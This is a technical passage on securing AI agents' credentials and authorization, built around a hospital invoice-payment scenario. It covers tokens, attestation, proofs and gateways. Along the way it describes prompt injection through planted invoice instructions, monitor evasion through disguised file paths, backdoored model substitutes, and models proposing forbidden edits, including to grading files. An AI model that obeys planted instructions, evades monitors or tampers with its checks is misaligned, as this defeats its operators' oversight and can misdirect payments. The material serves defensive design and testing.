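A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims, in a World Wide Web Consortium format, that its holder keeps and presents when needed. A licensing board could issue one to a nurse, and a hospital could check it without calling the board. A verifiable credential can also contain an agent's limits, but the service and issuer have to agree on what the claims mean. Macaroons and Biscuits are capability tokens that any holder can restrict further.

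| Format | What the signature protects | Who can check it | Check without contacting the issuer | Detail of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE identity | The program's name, and its public key in a certificate | Services that trust the organisation's root keys | Yes | None |
| OAuth token with scopes | Agent, service, expiry and scopes, if the issuer signs the token | Services with the issuer's public key, or only the issuer if the token is an unsigned string | Only if signed | Broad permissions |
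| OAuth token with rich details | The same fields plus structured limits | The same | Only if signed | Payees, amounts and other agreed fields |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer's claims about the holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes, apart from revocation | Whatever the agreed claims can express |
| Macaroon | An identifier and every restriction | Only services with the secret root key | Yes | Any condition the service can test |
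| Biscuit | Rights and every restriction | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | Rules in a logic language |

Checking offline keeps payments running if the issuer fails, but the service then relies on whatever revocation list it last received.

For 50 agents inside one hospital group, a signed OAuth token with rich details is probably the easiest choice. Prakash, who proposes an alternative to OAuth, still considers OAuth better for authentication within a single organisation because the software is mature. A SPIFFE identity could help the agent collect that token. Hardt (2026) points out in *AAuth Protocol* that SPIFFE is less useful across organisations. In Hardt's draft, each agent's public key is published at a known web address, so an outside service can check the agent's signed requests without registering it first.

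### A key for each action

The hospital's token gives agent 17 standing permission for a working day. Issuing a separate capability for each action would limit what a thief could do with a stolen one. *AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, proposes a way to derive such capabilities from a secret.

The hospital would keep a root secret and derive a second secret from it for accounts payable. Combining the accounts-payable secret with a full description of one action, including the operation, resource, time window and limits, produces a private key for that action alone. The same description always produces the same key, but changing $3,200 to $3,300 produces a different one. A key for one action does not reveal the root secret or the key for any other action.

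The agent never holds the root or accounts-payable secret. It has a signed permit to request keys from a mint, which holds the necessary secret and derives the keys. The payment system can check a signature made with one of these keys offline, against a public record of the action. It must get that record from a source it trusts, because anyone can create a key and write a record to match.

A thief who took the key for the glove payment could at most repeat that payment. McPhillips acknowledges that the offline check does not detect such repeats, so the payment system must record which actions it has already carried out. By contrast, a thief who could use both the standing token and its private key could spend the agent's whole daily budget.

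Minting a key for each payment is practical. If each agent schedules 20 payments a day, the hospital needs 1,000 keys a day. Minting one for every request would take a million a day and delay the agent before each invoice it reads. The hospital could therefore use the standing envelope for reading and separate keys for payments. It would still need the $5,000 and $40,000 limits to determine which keys the mint grants.

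### Stopping a copied token from working

Bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, remain common in agent software. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools. Of these, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In a 2025 attack on users of Nx, a software development tool, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools installed there to search for secrets.

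OAuth has its own method of proof of possession, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define. The agent signs a small proof for every request and sends it with the token. The proof for the $3,200 glove payment would contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| jti | A serial number for this proof |
| htm | The request method, here POST |
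| htu | The address of the payment service, without any query |
| iat | The time of signing, 10:14 |
| ath | The hash of the agent's token |
| nonce | A recent unpredictable value from the service, if it supplies one |

The proof's header contains the agent's public key. The service checks the proof with that key, then confirms that the key matches the token's "cnf" field.

A thief who captures both the token and a proof could resend them to the same address. Fett and colleagues therefore tell services to accept a proof only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, and suggest that services reject proofs whose serial numbers they have already seen. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can also create proofs with future dates, copy them and use them later without the private key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer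 to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value it recently issued, because nobody can include a value that the service has not yet chosen.

DPoP does not sign the request body, where the hospital's payment system reads the payee and amount. A proof made for a $3,200 payment to the glove firm is equally valid for a $4,900 payment to another supplier. Encryption protects the body in transit, but many organisations decrypt requests at a gateway before passing them on. Compromised software at the gateway could change the payment without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple, though they allow extensions that sign more of the request.

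The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* offers a standard way to close this gap. The harness hashes the body and puts the hash in the Content-Digest header. It then signs that header together with the method, the address and the header that contains the token. The service checks the signature, hashes the body it received and compares the result with the hash in Content-Digest. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the old hash in place.

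These signatures can also cause legitimate requests to fail. A gateway that compresses a request's body changes the body's hash, so the gateway must add its own signature that the service accepts. Repeated failures may tempt staff to turn off checking temporarily. If nobody turns it back on, staff will not be able to tell from valid requests, which succeed with or without checking.

### Hardware keys and limits signed by a person

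Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, proposed in November 2026, combines keys held in hardware with limits signed by a person. The design adapts passkeys, the key pairs that many websites accept instead of passwords. A passkey works on only one site, and the browser identifies which site the user has reached, so a convincing fake page cannot obtain a usable signature. But a person has to approve each use, for example with a fingerprint, so passkeys are unsuitable for an agent working alone.

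In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, and the model cannot change the address. If a planted instruction sends the agent to a fake payment site, the authenticator has no key for that site.

A person sets the limits in a document called a mandate. It specifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. The person signs the mandate with a passkey. Normally a passkey signs a challenge from a website, but here the challenge is the mandate's hash, so existing passkeys work without modification.

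When the agent authenticates, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record containing the service's address, a fresh challenge, the intended action, the mandate's hash and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter has not risen, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes the credential. Once all its checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token that requires DPoP.

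For the $1,850 laundry payment, the authenticator would send the details to the supervisor's phone for a signature. The service could also require a minimum level of key protection, such as a TPM, without having to interpret every hardware maker's evidence.

Ganesan has not built or measured the full system. On a desktop computer, the authenticator relies on ordinary software to identify the program requesting a signature, and an administrator can defeat that check. Each mandate identifies a particular agent's credential, so the hospital would need at least 50 signatures to renew them all. Signing 50 near-identical documents every morning would risk consent fatigue, so longer-lasting mandates with short-lived tokens seem more practical.

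### Adding a restriction that nobody can remove

An agent may start another agent (a sub-agent) to do part of its work. If it passes on its own token and key, the sub-agent gets all of the first agent's rights. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose rights the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short string. Nobody can produce the right string without the key, and the string does not reveal the key. The service starts with a secret root key K and an identifier for the token, then adds two restrictions:

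```text
s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action is read or pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time is before 18:00")
```

The finished token contains the identifier, both restrictions and s2, but not K, s0 or s1. Each string serves as a signature on everything so far and as the key for the next restriction.

Suppose the invoice agent wants a sub-agent to read but not pay. It computes

```text
s3 = HMAC(s2, "action is read")
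```

and passes on the identifier, all three restrictions and s3. To remove the new restriction, the sub-agent would have to present s2. It has only s3, and working back to s2 would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. To change "read" to "pay", it would have to compute HMAC(s2, "action is pay"), which also requires s2. It cannot recompute the chain from the beginning because it does not have K.

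The sub-agent gains nothing by adding "action is pay" as a fourth restriction, because the service accepts a request only if every restriction holds, and no request can be both a read and a payment. To check the token, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the final string with the one in the token, then tests each restriction. This protection fails if the sub-agent finds the invoice agent's original token, for example in a shared log.

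A restriction can also require proof from another service. The hospital could issue a macaroon that permits the laundry payment only if an approval service confirms the supervisor's consent. The approval service would confirm it by issuing a second macaroon, which the agent sends with the first. The payment system can check both without contacting the approval service.

Macaroons have an important weakness compared with public-key signatures, because any service that holds the key K needed to check them can also create tokens with any rights. This is acceptable if the payment system checks only its own tokens, but risky if ten systems share the key. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Madden (2024) describes macaroons that use standard OAuth fields as restrictions, including "cnf", which lets the holder tie the token to a key. Madden also warns that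 macaroons have no formal standard.

*CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons between agents, points out that an agent in the middle of a chain can read the listed restrictions but cannot check them, because it lacks K. A malicious agent could show it a false restriction, and an accomplice further along could put the true one back. The final token would pass, even though the middle agent had relied on false information. The attackers would not gain rights beyond those in the original token, but they could get an honest agent to approve something it would have refused.

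### Public-key chains and token exchange

Biscuit, an open token format, lets any service with the issuer's public key check a token without sharing a secret root key, so the service cannot issue new tokens itself. The issuer signs the first block, which contains the rights and a new public key, and gives the holder the token with the matching private key. The holder uses that key to sign a block containing restrictions and another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The recipient cannot drop the last block because the shorter token would need the previous private key. Since the newest private key travels with the token, a plain Biscuit is still a bearer token.

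Prakash's invocation-bound capability tokens build on Biscuit. The first block contains the original rights, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each delegating agent adds a block, signed with its own key, that identifies the recipient, narrows the rights and gives a reason. The simpler version for a single agent is an ordinary JWT.

Prakash measured token size and processing time on one Apple laptop. The simple token was 356 bytes long and took 0.049 milliseconds to check with software written in Rust. Each delegation added 340–380 bytes, and a chain of five took 0.745 milliseconds to check. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, all token operations took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%. For the hospital, checking a million tokens a day, each with one delegation, would take about five minutes of processor time. Cryptography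 is therefore unlikely to slow the agents noticeably, although these figures exclude delays on a busy production network.

Prakash's software also refused all 600 attempts in a test of six kinds of attack. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six, including widened rights and forged tokens, but did not enforce the maximum number of delegations or the requirement to give a reason. The test shows the software performs the checks it was designed for. The software does not stop someone from copying a token and using it before it expires.

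Each of Prakash's tokens sets a budget ceiling but does not track spending. If the invoice agent gave ten sub-agents $40,000 each, every budget would be within the original limit, but the sub-agents could together spend $400,000. The payment system must therefore count all their payments towards agent 17's daily total.

A macaroon can contain any condition that the service knows how to test, and Birgisson and colleagues use expiry times and numerical ranges in their examples. Prakash considers macaroons too limited to express budgets and time limits, but the need to share K is a stronger reason to choose public-key chains.

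In OAuth token exchange, the invoice agent instead asks the issuer for a new, narrower token for the sub-agent. The issuer can refuse or record the request, and can bind the new token to the sub-agent's key, but delegation stops if the issuer is unavailable. Prakash objects that the new token loses the record of earlier delegations. The token exchange standard does have an optional field that can list earlier agents, but it requires services to base access decisions only on the current agent.

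*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker written in about 160 lines of Python. Each exchange produces a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the last and works only with the recipient's SPIFFE identity. In tests, the broker blocked four attacks that succeeded in the default setup: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra rights and a compromised sub-agent. The broker checks every tool call without consulting a model.

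*AgentCap* (2026) puts stricter rules on signed chains. An administrator must specify which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times. For each request, the service rechecks every link, including whether anyone has revoked it.

### Giving a sub-agent read-only access

At 10:20, agent 17 starts a sub-agent to look for duplicate invoices from the glove firm. With a public-key chain that ties each delegation to the recipient's key, the handover works as follows:

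1. The sub-agent's harness creates a key pair and sends agent 17 the public key.
2. Agent 17 adds a block that permits the holder of that key to read invoices until 10:50. It leaves out supplier records and payments, allows no further delegation, and gives "find duplicate glove invoices" as the reason.
3. Agent 17 signs the block and passes on the chain, but keeps its own private key.
4. The sub-agent requests an invoice and signs the request with its own key.
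5. The service checks the issuer's signature, agent 17's signature and the sub-agent's signature. It then confirms that reading invoices is within both the original rights and the narrower ones.

Suppose an invoice contains a planted instruction to pay a different supplier, and the sub-agent attempts the payment. The service refuses because the sub-agent's block does not permit payments. Removing that block would leave the original rights in the chain, but the sub-agent still could not use them because they are tied to agent 17's key, which it cannot sign with.

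The sub-agent can still do harm with read-only access. It could report that a genuine invoice is a duplicate, or pass the planted instruction to agent 17, which can make payments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that in long delegation chains each agent may pass instructions along without questioning them. Agent 17 should therefore treat the sub-agent's report as untrusted data, and the payment system should apply its usual checks to any payment that follows.

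### Testing widened and copied tokens

Staff can test the credentials in the same copy of the payment system that they used for the envelope. They first confirm that a valid request succeeds, then change one thing at a time:

| Attempt | Why the service should refuse |
|---|---|
| Change "read" to "pay" in the sub-agent's block | Agent 17's signature no longer matches |
| Add another block that permits payments | The new rights are wider than the sub-agent's |
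| Remove the sub-agent's block | The sub-agent cannot sign with agent 17's key |
| Copy a token and sign with a new key | The key does not match the one in the token |
| Resend a complete signed request | The service has already seen its serial number |
| Change $3,200 to $4,900 after signing | The body no longer matches its hash |
| Send the accounts-payable token to payroll | The token is for a different service |

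The log should record the correct reason for each refusal. If the service rejects the altered payment only because its token has expired, the test doesn't show that the service checks the body.

Staff should repeat the copied-request test on every server that accepts payments. Servers that share an address may not share a list of used serial numbers, so each could accept the same request once. Sending two identical copies to different servers at the same time will show whether the glove firm gets paid twice.

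## Tying a credential to the software that is actually running

Proof of possession keeps a thief from using a copied token elsewhere, but any software on agent 17's machine that can reach the private key can sign with it. If an intruder replaced the invoice-lookup tool, or an administrator switched to a cheaper model, the agent's requests would still carry valid signatures. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that current methods authenticate the container but do not check its contents. A valid credential shows which process sent a request, but not which model, instructions or tools are inside that process or what it will do next.

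Several proposals narrow this gap by tying the credential to more than a key. They differ on which parts of an agent may change without a new signature.

### Hashing the model, instructions and tools

An agent's model and tools determine what it can do, and they change fairly rarely. The conversation changes with every request, but it only affects which of those abilities the agent uses. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, therefore proposes a certificate that covers the model and tools and leaves out the conversation. For agent 17, it might record the following:

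| Component | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name and exact version |
| Standing instructions | Hash of the text |
| Invoice lookup, version 2.3 | Hash of the source code, permission to read invoices |
| Supplier lookup, version 1.8 | Hash of the source code, permission to read supplier records |
| Payment scheduling, version 4.1 | Hash of the vendor's public description, permission to schedule payments |

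The row for standing instructions is an addition to Zhou's design. The hospital needs it because a new sentence in those instructions could change the agent's behaviour as much as a new tool could.

The issuer puts the tool entries in a fixed order so that the same tools always produce the same hash, then hashes the list and signs the hash as part of the certificate. When a request arrives, the service checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted root and compares the hash of the agent's current tool list with the one in the certificate. It then checks that the agent's trust level is high enough for the resource and that nobody has revoked the certificate. Adding or altering a tool changes the hash, so every later request fails until the issuer signs a new certificate.

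These checks take little processing time. On an Apple M2 computer, Zhou measured 5.1 microseconds to hash a list of ten tools and 97 microseconds to verify the certificate chain. The whole process, including a signed log entry, took about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call. That comes to roughly ten minutes of processing for the hospital's million daily requests.

Updates are more of a burden. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. The computing time is negligible, but someone should review each update before the issuer signs. Otherwise the new signature provides little assurance. Zhou suggests reducing this work by approving a range of versions, such as any 2.x release, and renewing short-lived certificates automatically. A malicious version 2.4 would fall inside the approved range, so the hospital should approve exact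 versions of any tool that can schedule payments.

Tools with secret source code are harder to cover. Zhou hashes only their public description (the name, version, and input and output formats). A vendor could rewrite the payment tool without changing any of these.

If agent 17's own machine compiles the current tool list, malicious code there can load an altered tool and still send the old list. The hospital therefore needs a measurement that such code cannot falsify.

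### Letting the hardware do the measuring

Attestation can start in software. SPIRE, the reference implementation of the SPIFFE identity standard, runs a program on each machine that checks each process before the process gets a certificate. The program checks details such as the account the process runs under and the hash of its container image, the package it was started from. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get agent 17's identity just by asking for it. But an attacker who controls the operating system could give SPIRE false details.

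Hardware attestation moves the measurement out of the operating system's reach. A TPM, the security chip mentioned earlier, records hashes of what a machine loads as it starts. A trusted execution environment goes further and runs code in a protected area of memory that neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read. With such an environment, the hospital would issue agent 17's credential in five steps:

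1. The security team builds the approved version of the agent and records its hash.
2. The machine loads the agent into protected memory, and the hardware hashes it.
3. The agent creates its key pair inside the protected memory.
4. The issuer sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number together with the hash and the agent's public key.
5. The issuer checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, compares the hash with the approved one and signs a credential for that public key.

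The random number stops an attacker from reusing old evidence. Including the public key stops an attacker from forwarding evidence from a healthy machine to get a credential for a key held elsewhere.

Zhou's benchmarks do not include hardware attestation, but speed hardly matters if the hospital attests its agents at each morning's renewal, because it then needs only 50 rounds a day. Most of the expense and work will probably come from getting suitable machines and keeping the approved hashes up to date. If staff patch the agent but forget to update its hash, all 50 agents will fail to get credentials at 07:30.

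A hash taken when the agent loads does not cover anything the agent loads later. Zhou points out that an attested agent can still acquire tools while it runs, so the hospital also needs the tool list, and the attested code should produce that list. Otsuka and colleagues add that a trusted execution environment will still run an agent that a planted instruction has hijacked.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat some of the protections of its trusted hardware. A hospital can restrict who enters its own server room, but if it rents servers, it depends on the cloud provider to restrict access.

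### Keeping the limits fixed while the agent learns

Hashing every component suits an agent that stays the same between releases. But some agents store memories, write themselves new skills or update their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the first such change makes a hash of the software out of date. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves weights, memory, skills and tool versions out of the agent's identity. It hashes only what the operator has authorised: the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and the upper limit on its authority.

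Anyone can recompute this hash, called the identity digest, when the agent starts. A gate then intercepts each action, predicts its effect and refuses the action if that effect would exceed the limit. The gate ignores the action's name because an agent could label an edit "update value" while changing the file used to grade its work. The agent may tighten its limits by itself, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and produces a new digest.

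For a run of n checks, Qin and colleagues prove that

Pr(any executed action exceeds the limit) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) is the probability that the gate underestimates the effect of at least one action, δ_impl is the probability that an action bypasses the gate, and δ_hash is the probability that someone substitutes different limits behind the same digest. The proof assumes that the parts of the agent that learn cannot write to the limits, the gate's code or the store of signatures. The gate therefore checks actions against fixed limits, and a forbidden action can get through only if the gate or the digest fails. The bound does not depend on what the agent has learned.

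Everything now depends on judging effects correctly, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no method can do this for arbitrary code. They tested four monitors on 32 attempts to reach forbidden files, with four kinds of target and eight disguises:

| Monitor | Forbidden attempts it allowed |
|---|---|
| Blocks listed names and stated intentions | 75% |
| Searches for forbidden text | 50% |
| Works out the file's real location before running | 25% |
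| Also watches which file the program opens | 0% |

The best monitor tracks only files that the agent's own process opens, so it would need further tracing to cover separate programs the agent starts.

In another test, two small open models tried to fix faulty code while being told repeatedly that it still failed. Without a gate, one model proposed forbidden edits in 27% of runs and the other in 31%. On its worst task, each model did so in all 12 runs. The gate blocked every such edit. The paper gives no figure for how much the gate slows each action.

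*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about robots, also includes the list of the agent's capabilities in the digest and requires a signature for a change of model supplier. In *Governed Individuation*, a new version of an existing tool still leaves the digest unchanged, and the operator relies on the gate to catch whatever the tool does. Zhou's certificate would fail as soon as the tool changed. The invoice agent doesn't need to acquire skills, so the hospital is better off with Zhou's certificate.

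### Proving which code ran

Hardware attestation requires the hospital to trust the hardware maker. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic proof instead. It identifies an agent by a commitment to its program, a value that works much like a hash. The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that this exact program produced a given output from given inputs. Another party can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing its private data. A thief with the agent's signing key still could not pass off different code as the agent, because that code could not produce a valid proof for the original commitment.

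The process begins by matching the operator's face with a stored template and the agent's configuration with a hash recorded on a blockchain. After that, the agent produces a proof for each turn of its work. Every proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a turn. Lin and colleagues measured these times and sizes on an Apple M1 computer:

| Stage | Time to create proof | Time to check it | Proof size |
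|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 kB |
| Agent's configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 kB |
| First turn of work | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 kB |
| Third turn of work | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 kB |

At 38 seconds each, proofs for one agent's 20,000 daily requests would take 211 hours. Proofs for 20 payments would take about 13 minutes, which is feasible. However, the hospital would have to replace the face check because its agents work unattended.

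In this design, the language model runs on a remote server outside the virtual machine. The proof can show that a reply came from a named provider's server, but not which weights produced it. Zhou also objects that the program's commitment stays the same when the agent gains a new tool at run time.

### Proving that one request fits the policy

A proof can also cover a single request. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines a relation that an agent can use to prove that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts involved. A bank could then confirm that a payment is within the hospital's limits without learning the limits.

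The agent sends a public statement

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

It contains the agent's public identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, an identifier for the policy version, a single-use number and a time. The agent keeps the private data w, which includes its secret key, the full request and context, and any attributes that the policy needs. The relation holds if all four of its conditions hold:

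R(x, w) = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

"Principal" here means the agent itself, not the hospital. Each condition, or conjunct, stops a different attack:

| Condition | What the agent proves | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | It knows the secret behind id | Another agent reuses agent 17's proof |
| Request | The private request matches h_q | A proof for $3,200 to the glove firm authorises $4,900 to someone else |
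| Context | The private context matches h_c | A proof made before a supplier's bank details changed supports a payment made afterwards |
| Policy | The attributes, request and context satisfy the policy | A correctly formed proof supports a request that the policy forbids |

The policy identifier stops a proof made under last month's limits from passing under this month's. As with DPoP, the gateway that checks the proofs uses the number and the time to reject any that are reused.

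The four conditions do not establish where the private attributes came from. The payment system would need to sign a figure such as the day's running total, for the same reason that the supplier's status must come from that system's records. The gateway must also compare h_c with its own records, or it will accept whatever context the agent chose.

The proof of concept implements only part of this relation. It ties a proof to the agent's secret and to a hash of its whole plan, and it has one policy built in. It leaves out the context and the policy identifier, provides no evidence of what the agent finally does, and does not handle chains of delegation. Nobody has independently audited the circuit, the set of arithmetic conditions that the proof covers. The circuit has 531 conditions, but computing a SHA-256 hash normally takes tens of thousands, so the prototype probably hashes the plan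 outside the proof. In that case, the proof does not establish that the hashed plan is the one that satisfied the policy.

Creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. The hospital's 1,000 daily payments would therefore take about 11 minutes of computing. The method also needs a trusted one-time setup, and a future quantum computer could break it. Inside the hospital, the payment system already sees both the payment and the limits, so it can compare them directly and get the same answer much faster. The proof is more useful when an outsider has to do the checking.

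### Between the check and the payment

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish three easily confused kinds of evidence. Agent 17's signature is evidence of identity, and a proof that its $3,200 request satisfies the policy is evidence of authorisation. Only a trustworthy record of the payment itself is evidence of execution, because the payment system could still do something different after the proof is created at 10:14.

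Suppose the payment system approves requests as they arrive but sends the money in a batch at 16:00. If the approval refers only to "payment 8841" and someone changes the amount in that record at 13:00, the system pays the new amount. Or the record may stay the same but the supplier's bank details change at 14:00. The payment needed no human approval in the morning, but under the hospital's envelope it should now wait for the supervisor.

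Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also explains why one of the monitors Qin and colleagues tested still missed a quarter of the attempts. In those cases, the program changed a different file from the one named at the check.

The payment system can close most of the gap by storing a hash of the full request with each approval. Just before the money moves, it recomputes the hash, reads the supplier's status again and checks that the credential is still valid. If it makes these checks and commits the payment in one indivisible database operation, nothing in that database can change between the checks and the payment. It then signs a receipt containing the same hash, so that a monitor can compare the payment with the approval. But if an attacker controls the payment system, the receipt may be false.

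### A model on someone else's servers

The hospital probably rents its model from a provider that does not release the weights, so it cannot hash them. Its certificate can contain only the provider's name for the model and a version label. Qin and colleagues note in *Governable Individuals* that providers replace the models they serve on their own schedules, so the software behind a stable name can change without anyone breaking a promise.

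A hash of a model's weights would identify the model but could not be used to predict its behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, and that instructions and earlier conversation also affect the output.

A customer can still look for signs of a substitution. Zhou proposes running recorded inputs through the declared model again, with randomness set as low as the service allows, and comparing the new outputs with the old ones character by character. In a test of nine models, repeated outputs from the same model matched at 54% of character positions on average, against 11% for outputs from different models. The method works much better for some models than others, since Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself at 99% of positions and Kimi K2.5 at only 17%.

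Suppose a substitute passes n such comparisons on randomly chosen inputs. Zhou shows that, with 99% confidence, it fails the comparison on at most this share of all similar inputs:

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 200 comparisons, the limit is 2.3%. If each of the hospital's 1,000 daily payments came from one input, a substitute could still behave differently on 23 of them. A substitute that misbehaved only when it read a particular supplier's name would probably pass. Zhou also altered three small open models to misbehave on certain triggers and detected at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration. However, these were easy to detect because the alterations had also changed the models' ordinary outputs.

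Questions about good judgement are less useful for detecting a change of model. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 24 multiple-choice questions about what an agent should do. Both models chose the sound answer to every question in all three rounds, so the answers would not have revealed a switch from one to the other.

### Swapping one tool

In a test on a working group of agents, Zhou replaced one of a research agent's tools with altered code under the same name. The certificate check caught the change, but ordinary OAuth, which does not examine an agent's tools, did not. In 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, the check raised no false alarms.

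The hospital can run a similar test in its copy of the payment system:

1. Have the unmodified agent 17 read an invoice, and confirm that the request succeeds.
2. Change one line of the invoice-lookup tool so that it also copies each invoice to a test file. Keep the tool's name and version, and the agent's key and credential.
3. Ask the agent to read another invoice. The request must fail, and the test file must stay empty.
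4. Restore the original tool, and confirm that requests succeed again.

Staff should then repeat the swap while the agent is running, because a system that hashes tools only at start-up would keep accepting requests until the next restart. They should also ask the payment tool's vendor for a test version that behaves differently but has the same public description. The hash check will miss that change, so the hospital needs another safeguard for the tool, such as a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates.

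In the last test, the harness loads the altered invoice tool but sends the original tool list. If the request succeeds, the service relies on a list that an attacker on the agent's machine could write, and the hospital needs to replace it with an attested one.

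## Checking every request before it takes effect

An agent can bypass signed limits and attested software if the payment system also accepts orders by a route that nobody checks, such as a shared folder. The principle of complete mediation, which dates from the 1970s, requires a check on every operation on a protected resource at the moment of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies this principle to agents by requiring a separate authorization decision for each tool call.

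### Deciding and enforcing

Most designs divide the work between two components, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point. The enforcement point intercepts the request, and the decision point checks it against the rules. When agent 17 tries to pay the glove firm $3,200, the enforcement point holds the request, sends the details to the decision point and acts on the reply. The hospital can then place enforcement points in front of payments, supplier records and payroll while keeping one set of rules. A working group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, is writing AuthZEN, a common interface for these queries and replies.

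The decision point needs more information than the agent's name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the record of who delegated the task, the value of the action, whether it is reversible, the remaining budget, and whether the instruction came from the principal or from content the agent retrieved. The decision point returns one of the same three verdicts as in the hospital's envelope.

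*Mandato* (2026) proposes a gateway of this kind for MCP tools. Agents connect to it as if it were the tool server, so neither the agents nor the tools need changes. The enforcement component is deliberately small, and a separate service looks up the mandate, any revocations and the running quotas. When a call needs approval, the reviewer sees it next to the clause that triggered the review. For the laundry payment, the supervisor would see the payee and the $1,850 alongside the rule about recent changes to bank details. This is easier to judge than a block of raw data.

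### Where to put the check

A request from agent 17 passes through several layers of software before money moves, and the hospital could check it at any of them:

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | How to bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the tool call and its arguments | What the tool does after the call | Run code on the agent's machine that contacts the service directly |
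| Tool gateway | Calls and results from every agent that uses it | Tools built into the agent, and effects behind a tool | Connect to the service without going through the gateway |
| The service itself | The actual operation and the records it changes | What the agent read elsewhere and why it made the request | Use another entrance, such as a database login |
| Network | Destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | The meaning of a request to a permitted destination | Send data through a permitted destination |
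| Operating system | Files, programs and connections that a process opens | Payees, amounts and actions on remote systems | Exploit a flaw in the system or a helper program with more rights |

A check in the agent framework is the easiest to add. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, runs read-only tools by itself but requires the user's approval for other calls, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues' *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). But the framework is also the layer closest to the software an attacker is trying to control. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August against relying only on safeguards built into a model or framework. For riskier deployments, the centre recommended sandboxes, which confine a program to the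 resources it needs, and networks that refuse connections by default.

However, network rules cannot be used to judge a payment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise notes that if the network permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. Operating-system controls have a similar limit, but they catch actions that never appear as tool calls. ceLLMate, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, intercepts a browser agent's web requests. Someone has to specify which requests count as "making a purchase", and a mistake makes the rule cover the wrong requests.

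Vendors have started to combine layers. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform pairs runtime controls called OpenShell with optional hardware monitoring.

The hospital should put its main check in the payment system, or in a gateway directly in front of it, because every payment has to go through there. If it chooses a gateway, the payment system must refuse connections from anywhere else. Mandato does this with mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity with certificates. The tool servers accept only the gateway's certificate, so an agent that finds their address still cannot connect. Network rules provide a second barrier in case somebody misconfigures mutual TLS.

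### Keeping secrets away from the model

An intermediary can hold the agent's password or API key so that it stays out of the model's context. If the key were in the context, a planted instruction could make the model copy it into an email or a web address. Telling the model never to reveal the key would not help much, because the attack works by overriding instructions.

This intermediary, called a secret broker, runs as a separate process. Agent 17 sends the broker a signed request without the key. The broker checks the request against the envelope, adds the key and forwards the request to the payment system. It then removes any copy of the key from the reply, including from error messages. The broker must take the payment system's address from its own settings, because otherwise the agent could name an attacker's server and the broker would send it the key.

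Ordinary sessions need the same treatment. The National Cyber Security Centre advises considering API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines) and authenticated sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do. MiniScope, the permission system described earlier, also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and makes requests on its behalf.

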